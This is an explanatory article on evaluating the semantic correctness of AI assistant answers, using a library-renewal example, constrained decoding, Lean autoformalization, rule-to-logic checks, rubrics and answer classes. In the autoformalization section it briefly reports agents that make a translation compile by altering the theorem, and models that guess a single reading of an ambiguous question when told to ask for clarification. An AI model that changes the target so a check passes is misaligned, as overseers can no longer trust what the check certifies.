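# How to assess whether an AI assistant's answers are semantically correct when correct meaning has no formal specification

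## What formal checks can and cannot establish about an answer

An AI assistant is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that takes a request in ordinary language and returns either text or a structured command for other software to carry out. Anyone who builds or buys one needs to know how often its answers are right. Some of this can be checked by a program, such as whether a reply parses, whether a date field holds a date, or whether a piece of code compiles. It is harder to check whether the reply is right for the person who asked, because in most conversations nobody has defined a right answer in a form that a program can apply. For whatever formal checks cannot settle, evaluators use written criteria, human judges, statistical corrections and experiments on the conversation itself.

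Suppose a library runs a chat assistant, and a reader whose borrowed book is two days overdue types "Can I renew it if it's late?" The assistant has to pass its decision to the library's software as a structured record, and it returns `{"action":"renew","item":"card","allowed":true}`. The software accepts the record because it fits the library's schema, a formal description of which fields a record must have and which values each field may take. In this schema, `item` may be `book` or `card`, and `allowed` may be true or false. But the reader meant the book, and this library lets readers renew an overdue book only if nobody else has reserved it, whereas they can renew an expired membership card at any time.

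The record has syntactic validity, meaning that it has the required form, but it lacks semantic correctness, because what it says is not right for the user's question in its context. Testing for either property requires a test oracle, the software testers' term for any means of telling a correct output from an incorrect one, such as a program, an answer key or a person. A program can serve as the oracle where there is a specification, a statement of which outputs are correct that is precise enough for a program to apply. The library's schema is a very good specification of form, but checking a record against it doesn't establish whether the record's meaning is right. The record above fits the schema and is wrong, while a record with `"item":"book"` and `"allowed":"yes"` would break the schema but could still hold the right decision.

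Testers speak of the test oracle problem where no affordable oracle exists. A sorting routine does not raise it, since a few lines of code can confirm that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input. The library assistant raises it in full. (One partial way round is a metamorphic relation, a rule saying how outputs should relate when inputs change in a known way.)

An answer in a valid record can still be wrong in different ways, and each takes a different check to catch. Suppose the assistant understands that the reader means the book and replies that readers may never renew overdue books. That is false, and anyone with the rule book can show it. The record about the card is a true answer to another question, since readers may renew a card late, and a fact-checker who looked only at the reply would pass it. Or suppose the assistant replies that the library does renew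 overdue books, but leaves out the condition about reservations. Nothing in the reply is false, but a reader who relies on it may end up with a fine. To catch the omission, the judge has to consider what the reader needed to know.

### Forcing the form

Developers who want valid records every time use constrained decoding. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Constrained decoding filters the tokens before the model picks. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a form it can consult quickly. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) describes two widely used tools. Outlines turns the schema into a finite-state machine, in effect a table of states and permitted moves. XGrammar compiles a grammar and produces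 a bitmask with one bit per token. During generation, the tool tracks which state the text has reached, works out which tokens could legally come next, and sets the probability of every other token to zero. The model picks from the rest, and the process repeats until the record is complete.

Write *x* for the user's request, *y* for the output so far, *p*(*v* | *x*, *y*) for the model's probability of token *v*, and *A*(*y*) for the set of tokens that the schema permits after *y*. The constrained probability is then

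*p*′(*v* | *x*, *y*) = *p*(*v* | *x*, *y*) / Σ *p*(*u* | *x*, *y*), with the sum over all *u* in *A*(*y*),

for tokens in *A*(*y*), and zero for all others. The permitted set depends on the schema and on the text so far. The request *x* plays no part in it, and this is why the guarantee covers form only. In the library example, once the output has reached `"item":"`, the filter rules out `shelf` and leaves both `book` and `card`. If the model gave `card` a probability of 0.5 and `book` 0.3, the filter raises these to 0.625 and 0.375. The wrong word was ahead before and it is still ahead. As long as generation does not hit a length limit halfway through, the record will parse, and nothing more follows.

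Several measurements from 2026 score form and content separately, which shows how much the guarantee helps in practice. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares a model's function call (its request for other software to act) with the expected function and arguments. Verma ran each model with and without a schema, using five random seeds and 40 items per category per seed. A separate category contained requests for which the model should make no call.

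| Model | Valid format, without → with schema | Accuracy, without → with schema | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.845 → 1.000 | 0.520 → 0.575 | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.555 → 0.555 | 0.790 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.545 → 0.545 | 0.460 |

For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised format validity by 0.155 and accuracy by 0.055. It added nothing for the two models that already wrote valid calls. Verma suggests that the small accuracy gain came from calls that were right in substance but that the parser had rejected for their form. That seems likely, though confirming it would take the item-by-item results, which the book does not print. The last column is perhaps the most worrying for anyone deploying such a system. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have almost identical accuracy, yet Mistral made a call in more than half of the cases that needed none. Verma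 had to drop a fourth model family from the comparison because the scorer could not read its format. The scorer marked that model's real calls as invalid and counted it as correct when it made no call, so a formatting problem appeared in the results as a difference in content.

Chavan tested five smaller models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. Without a token filter to enforce the schema, each model's outputs fitted it on between 11 and 14 of the tasks; with the filter, all outputs did. The filter also corrected some errors of content. Two models had been writing receipt prices as text, "4.98" in quotation marks, and their scores on that task went from zero to full marks once the filter forced a number. Other errors remained. One task called for two function calls, a web search and then an email, but the smallest model made only the search under every condition. Its output was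 still valid because the schema required only one call or more. This is an omission in the sense described above, and a token filter could not have made up for the model's failure to plan the email.

On the same task, a slightly larger model made both calls with all parameters present and scored 1.000, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring rule for function calls gave half its weight to choosing the right functions and half to including the required parameters, so the score meant to measure content partly measured form. Differences in form can also be counted as errors of content. Before Chavan normalised spelling and punctuation, the scorer had counted ten acceptable answers as content errors, in addition to 13 real ones.

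Enforcing a schema during decoding can make answers less accurate. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to book calendar appointments, with 200 requests in each of two modes. Every output fitted the schema in both modes, but 91.5% were correct when the prompt merely asked for the format and 48.0% when the decoder enforced it. Nearly all the new errors were in the duration field. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting, and the model produced a record that a calendar would have accepted, with the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes.

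In a broader set of 15,000 generations by three small models, enforcement raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%, though one of the three models improved. Verma found similarly uneven effects on school mathematics problems, where forcing the format instead of just asking for it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. One plausible explanation is that the filter acts on one token at a time, so it can lead a model to an answer that is valid at each step but wrong as a whole. Ray recommends letting the model work freely and formatting the answer afterwards. The formatted version kept the full 91.5%, but this was almost guaranteed because Ray produced it by re-formatting the free answers.

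All of these models are small, and the size of the gap may not be the same for the strongest current ones. Even in Chavan's set, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was nearly perfect on both counts without any constraint. The argument from the formula applies to models of any size, because the filter cannot find errors of meaning, even though a better model makes fewer of them.

### When there is a formal statement of the truth

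A schema is a weak specification, and the strongest ones come from mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic, which in practice requires a computer. Many mathematicians now use Lean for this. An author, human or AI, writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as code, and a small trusted component, the kernel, checks the proof step by step. The kernel can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Lean's community strongly recommends running several independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof of its own correctness, so these checks are about as reliable as machine checking gets.

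Proof checkers verify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but they can't tell whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, puts that question first among those to ask about any machine-checked result and gives a two-line example. The code defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the statement that, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* differs from *cⁿ*. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because the checker will then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

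The mismatch can also arise without any deception. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem. For one of them, on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proves a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code in these cases stated the main theorem, but a reader could wrongly assume from its presence that the main result had been checked.

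Reading the statement can itself be a large job. The Xena post describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, produced by the AI company Axiom, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and the post treats the fact that the proof worked as the best evidence that the statement was right. That is decent evidence, but it does not guarantee that the statement is right.

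A formal statement can compile and still fail to preserve the meaning of the original. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. There was no answer key, and one sentence may have several good formal versions, so the team accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models used as judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their own system, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read compiler errors, produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%). The judges accepted 131 of these (57.7% of all 227 statements). Three human reviewers, working blind, then checked all 67 rejections. By majority, they confirmed 54 as real errors and found the other 13 faithful. Of the 29.5-percentage-point gap between the compilation and acceptance rates,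 23.8 points were therefore errors of meaning that the compiler had let through, and the rest was overstrict judging.

One of the 54 shows how hard such an error can be to notice. In the textbook, a nonempty set of real *n* × *n* matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version translates this almost word for word, but the textbook assumes, without stating it, that the matrices are invertible. Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, assigns every non-invertible matrix the inverse 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. The three reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even experts reading the code did not all see the same problem.

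Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent with and without its tools. Without tools, 54 translations compiled, and 45 of those passed the judges. When the agent could read the compiler's error messages and try again, 203 compiled, and 127 of those passed. The feedback clearly helped, but the number of translations that compiled and failed on meaning rose from 9 to 76. An agent that revises a translation until it compiles will sometimes make it compile by changing the theorem.

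Newer models do much better. With no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, as sole judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model. Two other reviews by AI models, calibrated on the human labels, examined the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to the translator and most of the others to the judge. These results call for some caution because Opus 5.5 carried out one of those reviews and so assessed its own work, the textbooks are public and may have been in the training data, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Still, the translation problem has clearly shrunk for textbook statements. But a person, or a model that a person has checked, must still compare each original statement with its translation to determine whether they mean the same thing.

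*ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making the comparison itself formal. For each of 178 postgraduate and research-level theorems, it fixes an intended formal statement *T* and a set of simpler consequences, called shadows, that together are equivalent to *T*. If *T* says that *A* implies both *B*₁ and *B*₂, for instance, the shadows are "*A* implies *B*₁" and "*A* implies *B*₂". A system's version passes only if Lean can derive every shadow from it and can derive it from all the shadows together. The first condition rules out versions that are too weak, and the second rules out versions with extra demands. The verdicts matched those of experts in 98.8% of cases. Of the answers from the strongest system, Claude Opus 4.8 with a proof-writing toolkit, 61.8% compiled and 11.2% were right by this test. But the test depends on *T*, and experts had to confirm by reading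 that *T* matched the English theorem. They withdrew one problem after finding an error in its reference statement.

Experts may also be unable to settle whether a formal translation is right when the original's meaning depends on missing context, as with "it" in the library reader's question. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, trace a sentence about a vector space *V* from a linear algebra textbook. The textbook's author says earlier that scalars may be real or complex, but the sentence itself doesn't specify them. An established benchmark had published a formal version covering only the complex case, which later annotators judged unfaithful. When Feng and colleagues withheld such context from 146 items, 85 no longer had a determinate verdict, because reasonable readings disagreed about whether the translation was right. The best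 of eight models recognised only 28.2% of those 85 cases, and models mostly gave a definite verdict that the material could not support.

Formal checks work best when people have examined the meaning of the formal statement before there is an answer to check. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all have real part ½. The statement became part of Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and in number theory vetted it. It was short enough for them to examine properly. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof 17 million lines long, but nobody had to read it to know what it established. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that volunteers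 put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that the proof was of exactly that statement. Several checkers then passed the proof, and the communities certified it the next day.

### Turning a rule book into logic

Several systems now try to formalize rule books, such as those of libraries, banks and insurers, as Loeffler and Stoll formalized the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. These systems translate the written policy and each question and answer into the same logic, then pass both to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model does both translations. The model first extracts variables and rules from the policy document, then translates each question-and-answer pair into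 code for the solver.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a version of this for checking chatbots. Its policies consist of formal rules, a schema of variables and optional custom types, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. The software translates an exchange into premises and claims and scores its confidence in the translation from 0 to 1, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslation*. The solver then tests the claims against the premises and the rules.

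For the library the rules might read:

- if the item is a card, the reader may renew it;
- if the item is an overdue book that nobody else has reserved, the reader may renew it;
- if the item is an overdue book that someone else has reserved, the reader may not.

An assistant might answer "Yes, you can renew it" when the translation into logic records that the book is overdue but doesn't mention reservations. The solver then finds one situation in which the claim holds and another in which it fails. AWS labels this result "satisfiable", meaning that the claim is true or false depending on further assumptions. The check exposes an omission that would be easy to miss in a fluent reply. If the translation is correct, it will do so every time, for every combination of conditions the rules cover, and the solver's verdict is as reliable as arithmetic.

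Now suppose the translation records a card. The claim then follows from the first rule, so the answer is judged valid. No step in the logic is faulty, but a language model made an error when it turned "it" into a variable. The assistant made its error at the same point when writing its record.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a "valid" result covers only the parts of the input that the policy's variables capture. For example, if a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, the check may pass the claim if no variable records whether the note is fake. The check also can't tell whether a response is off-topic, so an answer to a different question can pass. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that the software returns "translation ambiguous" instead of a verdict when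 confidence in a translation falls below a set threshold. That is sensible, but it helps only when the translating software detects the ambiguity, and the results of Feng and colleagues on missing context suggest that even strong models often don't.

The translation of the policy needs the same scrutiny as the translation of the answer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that where a formal policy leaves out a required condition, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent". It proposes two checks before anyone deploys a policy: coverage, meaning that at least one formal rule represents each requirement in the text, and faithfulness, meaning that the text justifies each rule. A failure may come from the translation or from an ambiguity in the written policy, in which case somebody has to decide what the policy was supposed to mean. AWS has its customers write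 test questions with sample answers and the verdict they expect for each. Such tests catch many errors, but they can miss a wrong rule that gives the expected verdict on the cases tried. If the library's translator had dropped the condition about reservations, for example, every test with an unreserved book would still pass. *LeanGuard* (2026) points to research on incorrect translations of this kind, which leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

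How well this works depends a lot on the kind of rule. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) reports significant gains from logic on policies with objective conditions, using a fraction of the usual computation. On policies with subjective conditions, such as whether a message intends harm, errors in extracting the facts limited the benefit. "Overdue by fewer than seven days" is easy to express in logic, but "late for a good reason" becomes a variable whose value is still hard to decide. AWS itself says that automated reasoning cannot handle ambiguous situations and does not suit subjective decisions that require human judgement.

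Writing policies in logic from the start would remove translation errors, but people would still have to judge whether a policy matches their intent. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) study the rules that govern access to cloud systems. They find that administrators struggle to confirm that a policy permits exactly what they intend, and argue that this difficulty persists however the policy was written. Their tool helps people make that judgement by computing which requests a policy allows and describing them in readable terms, with a mathematical check that the description is accurate enough. In a user study, it raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%.

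### Why conversation has no such statement

In each of these cases, the formal check relies on a text that people can read and approve beforehand, such as a theorem, a rule book or a list of fields. An open conversation has no such text. Even if the library formalised all its rules, it would have no formal statement of what this reader was asking, because the reader had only just asked it, in seven words that depend on a situation the assistant may not know about. Even when the question is clear, "Yes, if nobody has reserved it", an offer to look up the reservation and a question about which book the reader means could all be good answers, and nobody could have listed them in advance.

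In an early formulation of the problem, *Semi-formal Evaluation of Conversational Characters* (Artstein, Gandhe and colleagues, 2009) argued that nobody can evaluate conversational systems fully formally, because dialogue depends heavily on context and theories of dialogue are too imprecise to specify a target output in advance. The paper describes the right output as fairly straightforward to specify for a speech recogniser, more controversial for a grammatical analysis, harder again for a representation of meaning or a translation, and close to open-ended for the choice of what to say next. It makes an exception for systems with a definite task, where one can measure whether the user completed it. The library can do this in part, since its database shows whether the book's due date moved. The database does not show whether the reader wanted it moved, or what a reader who only asked a question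 came to believe.

Their own system was Sergeant Star, a life-size animated character that answered questions about the US Army at conventions. It chose each reply from about 200 recorded ones, so its answers were always well formed, but they were still difficult to judge. The team transcribed real conversations and had people rate each reply from 1 to 5 for coherence, meaning whether it was appropriate given what came before it. They deliberately did not ask for ratings of correctness, because the character's purpose was to keep an audience engaged, and a well-placed request to repeat the question could do that as well as an answer. Rating only coherence would not be enough for a library. "Yes, you can renew your card even after it has expired" is a coherent reply to someone who asks about renewing something late, and a rater who saw only the transcript could well give it a 5.

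## Writing down what would count as a correct answer

The reply about the card could earn a 5 because nobody had told the rater what the reader wanted. If raters are asked only whether an answer seems right, each guesses the missing facts, and two who disagree can't tell whether they disagree about the answer or understood the question differently. A written standard settles those facts before rating begins. Writing one takes five steps: stating the user's purpose, fixing the context that the assistant had, listing the acceptable readings of the question, choosing an authority for each reading, and writing criteria that a second person could apply without consulting the first.

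### Purpose, context and readings

One sentence can state the purpose. In the invented library, the reader wants to keep the book without breaking a rule or running up a bigger fine. Assessors can use that sentence to decide what counts as an omission, and it also helps with errors that involve no false statement. A reader who asks how to return a book and borrow it again the same day has said nothing false, but renewing it would probably serve them better. *XYBench* (2026) tests assistants on misconceptions like this one, which checking for truth cannot detect because they are about method, not fact.

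The context should cover everything the assistant could see and nothing more. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public tests of whether AI systems apply written rules and found several that did not meet this standard. In one test, two records differed only in an annotation hidden from the assistant, but the reference answer (the one the test's makers had accepted in advance as correct) was "No" for one and a request for clarification for the other. In another, the answer to a tax question followed from the full statute, but the excerpt shown to the assistant left out the tax rates.

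Evaluators can write down context as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) adds "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". It keeps a follow-up question only if its answer would change the best reply. When judges saw such context, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among language models and by 3 to 5 among people.

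In the library example, suppose the reader has signed in. The account shows one book, two days overdue, and a membership card that is valid for months. The assistant can read the account and the library's rules but not the list of reservations. The Renew button on the website does not work for any book that someone else has reserved. Readers may renew before paying a fine, but renewing does not cancel the fine.

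The next thing to write down is the possible readings of the question. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, take the question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" and compute five defensible answers, from 13.66% to 15.67% a year, depending on the plan, the way of investing, the measure and the period. All five are correct. Because nobody can list every possible reading, they count a difference as material only if it moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance. In the library example, it is material whether the question is about a book or a card, but not whether the reader is already late or only planning ahead, since the answer is the same.

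*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) gives a useful checklist for finding the possible readings of a question. The question may lack a necessary part ("what's the capital?"), use a word or reference with several possible meanings ("the Giants"), leave the perspective open (did the First World War "break out" politically or militarily?), or omit the standard of comparison ("the best smartwatches"). The "it" in the library example is a reference with two possible meanings.

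### Four kinds of authority

**A reference answer** suits a question with one short, stable answer. The difficulty is deciding how far another answer may differ from it and still count. The classic treatment is by Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. They say that a second answer is good in place of a first if, given the question and its context, it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. Their raters answered up to four yes/no questions:

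1. Is the second answer completely different?
2. Would it convey at least the same information to someone asking this question, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

A yes to either of the first two ended the rating.

Whether one answer can replace another depends on which is the reference answer. "Yes, if nobody has reserved it" can replace a reference answer of "Yes", but not the other way round. It also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" only because the question asked which teachers were retiring. Raters accepted 55% of the answers that did not match a reference answer word for word, so exact matching would have marked many good answers wrong.

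**A source document** can serve as the standard when somebody else's text decides the answer, as with the library's loan rules. The standard should name the passage and the version in force. Evaluators can still misapply the text. Xiao and Cai found a tax test whose reference program skipped an instruction to enter zero when the result of a subtraction was negative. Restoring the step changed 27 of 300 reference answers, in one case from a refund of $387 to a tax bill of $703. The reference answer also has to fit the question. In another case, a worker asked who, other than a colleague and her union representative, could come to a meeting if company policy allowed it. The reference answer still listed the colleague and the representative, because the document did.

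**A rubric**, a written list of criteria that an answer must meet, suits requests with many good answers, such as drafting a notice. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote two to ten yes/no items per request before seeing any answers. Each item tested exactly one constraint. The items also covered implicit needs, so a walking tour for elderly people had to include rest breaks. Two annotators worked separately, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. When judge models picked the better of two answers, they were 27 percentage points less accurate with their own rubrics than with the human ones. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but a person should still read a model's rubric before anyone relies on it.

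Each rubric item should also state the fact it tests. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) rejects "Mentions the capital city of Canada" in favour of a version that names Ottawa. The same guidance suggests that a model should fail about half the items. That may help in training, but it makes little sense for a standard of correctness, because an assistant that is usually right should pass most items. *Rubricon* (2026) advises adding items, often beginning "Does not", for flaws that answers might show. This conflicts slightly with writing the rubric before seeing any answers, but evaluators can take the flaws from earlier conversations.

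Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, did this for a test built from 50 real group chats that included an assistant. They collected 423 negative reactions to its replies, kept 97 that corrected something about the group or its members ("not three, I did four sheets"), and turned the patterns into penalties. With *w* for a criterion's weight and *m* equal to 1 if the criterion is met and 0 otherwise, a reply scores

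*S* = Σ *w m* / Σ *w*, where the lower sum covers positive weights only.

Positive weights run from 1 to 3 and penalties from −1 to −3. Adding them lets strengths offset errors. For example, a travel reminder might earn all 9 available points but lose 2 for giving a departure date that the group has since changed. It would score 7/9, or 0.78, even though anyone who followed it would miss the train. Where one error can ruin an answer, the standard should state that explicitly rather than rely on the total score.

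**The user's own confirmation** can settle only what the user meant. If the library's reader replies "No, my card", that settles what "it" meant in that conversation. It doesn't show whether the assistant described the library's rule correctly, and a reader who says thank you may not have been fined yet. Most real standards therefore need more than one authority. The library needs its loan rules for the facts, the account or the reader for the meaning of "it", and a short rubric for what an answer must include.

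### Eight classes of answer

Marking answers only as right or wrong leaves out differences that matter to whoever has to fix the assistant. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, September 2026) sorts answers into eight classes by their relation to the question and a reference answer. The table uses the reference answer "Yes, you can renew an overdue book if nobody else has reserved it" and the context given above.

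| Class | Definition | Invented library answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical to the reference answer | "Yes, you can renew an overdue book if nobody else has reserved it." |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | "Late is fine, unless another reader has reserved the book." |
| Alternative-correct | Different, but also correct | "Press Renew in your account and the site will tell you whether you can keep the book." |
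| Overinclusive-valid | Correct, with true additions | "Yes, if nobody else has reserved the book. You can renew an expired card too." |
| Partial | Only part of what the question requires | "Yes, the library does renew overdue books." |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct, with false additions | "Yes, if nobody else has reserved the book, and renewing cancels your fine." |
| Invalid | Incorrect | "You can renew the book once you have paid the fine." |
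| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference answer or the question's premise | "No, you can never renew an overdue book." |

The rows run from best to worst. Written out, the order is

exact ≈ equivalent ≈ alternative-correct ≥ overinclusive-valid > partial > overinclusive-invalid > invalid ≥ contradictory.

The order ranks complete answers above incomplete ones, and incomplete answers generally above those that introduce something false. Yotkova and colleagues, who also use the order to test an automatic metric, call it a design choice and let neighbouring classes, such as overinclusive-valid and partial, be swapped to suit the application. On a telephone line that reads replies aloud, a long accurate answer may well be worse than a short one with a small gap. The published order is better for the library, because the gap can cost the reader money.

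I am less sure how partial and overinclusive-invalid answers compare. A reader who gets the full rule and a false remark about the fine may be better off than one who never hears about reservations.

People sorted about 1,000 answers from each of several models into these classes. GPT-4o gave 235 alternative-correct answers, which a strict comparison with the reference would have marked wrong. It gave 37 partial answers, compared with 251 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are old now, but a developer would respond quite differently to the two sets of results.

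The scheme has some gaps. "You can renew your card at any time" is true but doesn't answer the question about the book, so it has to be labelled invalid, as a false answer would be. Each answer gets only one label, so the scheme needs a rule for answers with two faults, such as "Yes, and renewing cancels your fine", which leaves out the condition and adds a falsehood. Human labels on 1,638 examples matched a model's well (0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance), but only one person labelled each example, so it is unclear how consistently people apply the classes.

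### Missing information and false premises

Even in published tests, many questions leave out something needed to settle the answer. Huang and colleagues ran a classifier on four tests, and it flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions in each as underspecified. The classifier was right on only 77% of an expert-checked set, so the figures are rough. In the example that gave their paper its title, the reference answer was Manchester City and GPT-4o answered Leicester City. GPT-4o's answer is a reasonable guess if "the championship" means the second tier of English football, which is called the Championship.

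How to handle such a question depends on the evaluation's purpose. Rewriting it makes sense when the reference answer already assumes one reading and the aim is to test knowledge. Huang and colleagues had models rewrite the questions without changing the reference answers, and scores rose in seven of eight comparisons. The rewriting models had access to those answers, so a person should check that the new wording doesn't give the answer away. But a rewritten question doesn't test how the assistant handles what users actually type.

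If real users do write this way, the question should stay as it is and the standard should accept more than one answer. Yadav and colleagues rank the assistant's options. It should first try to answer from what it knows about the user. If it can't, it should state the basis of its answer and name the alternatives that matter. It should ask only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when the data can't supply one. I think assistants that take actions need one exception. An assistant can explain two renewal rules in a sentence, but if it is about to renew something and doesn't know which item the reader means, it should ask first.

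When the correct response is a clarifying question, the standard has to specify that, or raters will mark the question as a failure to answer. Assistants don't readily ask for clarification. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77 on answerable questions and 0.32 on underspecified ones. The test's developers had seen models commit to one plausible reading even when instructed to ask.

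A question can also assume something false. If the reader's book is not due until Friday, "Your book isn't late yet" is the most useful answer, but under the eight classes it could count as contradictory because it rejects the question's premise. The reference answer should therefore include the correction. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) has a ready-made criterion for scoring these answers. The judge sees the question, the false assumption and the correct information, and gives 1 if the answer challenges the assumption and 0 if it goes along with it. The test also needs ordinary questions, because one made up only of false premises would reward systems for rejecting premises merely because they can't prove them. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that weak fact-checking leads systems to do this, which makes their answers to ordinary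 questions worse.

### Testing the standard before using it

The easiest way to test the standard is to write some bad answers and see whether it rejects them. Xiao and Cai did this with an office task in which an agent had to tell managers what their equipment would cost and whether the budget covered it. Replies that gave the right totals but reversed the conclusion about the budget received full marks. The reference answers also need to be checked against the source, using a different method from the one that produced them. For another test, rerunning the original program reproduced the same inconsistent values.

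Models can help identify suspect reference answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) manually reviewed every multiple-choice item that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong reference answers in a high-school statistics exam. On a larger scale, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions where at least half the models chose the same non-reference answer. An automatic verifier confirmed that the reference answer was wrong in 23.8% of the flagged cases it checked, but upheld it in 65.4%. Agreement among models is therefore a reason to recheck a reference answer, but not enough to show that it is wrong. Some items will remain unresolved even after review. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a review of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, verified 668 items without changes and 1,143 after revision, and marked 689 as uncertain.

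Finally, other people should try to apply the standard. In November 2026 Hu and colleagues reported such a trial on 120 items from their group-chat test. Three annotators, one of them an author, independently judged whether the cited message established each fact, whether a good response needed that fact, and whether the reference answer or rubric was valid. For the 40 items in which a fact had changed during the chat, they also checked that the new value was a true update and still current. A majority accepted 115 items, and all three accepted 101.

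Two of the five rejected items relied on a fact that overstated a tentative message, as if "I might come on Thursday" had become "is coming on Thursday". The other three cited a fact that the response didn't need, and their reference answer or rubric went beyond the request. In a closer review of 60 rubrics, 54 passed every check by majority, and the penalties were the weakest part.

These are good results, with two reservations. The team had excluded an earlier annotator, also an author, who rejected 24% of the items, while the other three rejected 5% to 10%. They concluded that this person had read the guidelines too strictly, and clarified the guidelines before the reported round. That may be right, but it also means the first version allowed two readings, even among people who wrote the paper. The annotators also didn't check whether any necessary fact was missing, because that would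 have meant reading each chat's whole history. A library item whose reference answer was only "Yes" could therefore pass all their questions.

### A standard for the library's question

Here is a complete standard for the invented example.

- Question: "Can I renew it if it's late?", as the first message in the chat.
- Purpose: the reader wants to keep the book without breaking a rule or running up a bigger fine.
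- Context: the reader has signed in. The assistant sees one book, two days overdue, a valid card and the library's rules. It can't see reservations.
- Readings: the book. The assistant may add the rule for cards but need not.
- Authority: the loan rules in force on the day of the test. If the reader later says what "it" meant, that replaces the reading above.
- Reference answer: "Yes, you can renew an overdue book if nobody else has reserved it."

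The rater answers yes or no to five criteria:

1. The answer addresses the overdue book.
2. It tells the reader that renewing a late book is possible, or how to find out at once.
3. A reader who acted on it would learn of any reservation before relying on the renewal.
4. It does not claim to know whether anyone has reserved this book.
5. It does not contradict the library's rules.

An answer is correct if it meets all five criteria. If it fails only criterion 3, it is partial. If it meets the first three but fails 4 or 5, it is correct with a false or unsupported addition. Any other answer is wrong. If the assistant asks which item the reader means, the rater judges the answer that follows and records the extra turn. Before raters use the standard, a colleague who did not write it should use it to sort the eight answers in the table. The first four should come out correct, the fifth partial,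 the sixth correct with a false addition, and the last two wrong.

Three changes of context call for different verdicts:

- If the reader has not signed in, the assistant must either give both rules, saying which is for books and which for cards, or ask which item the reader means.
- If the account shows that the book is not due until Friday, the answer must say so.
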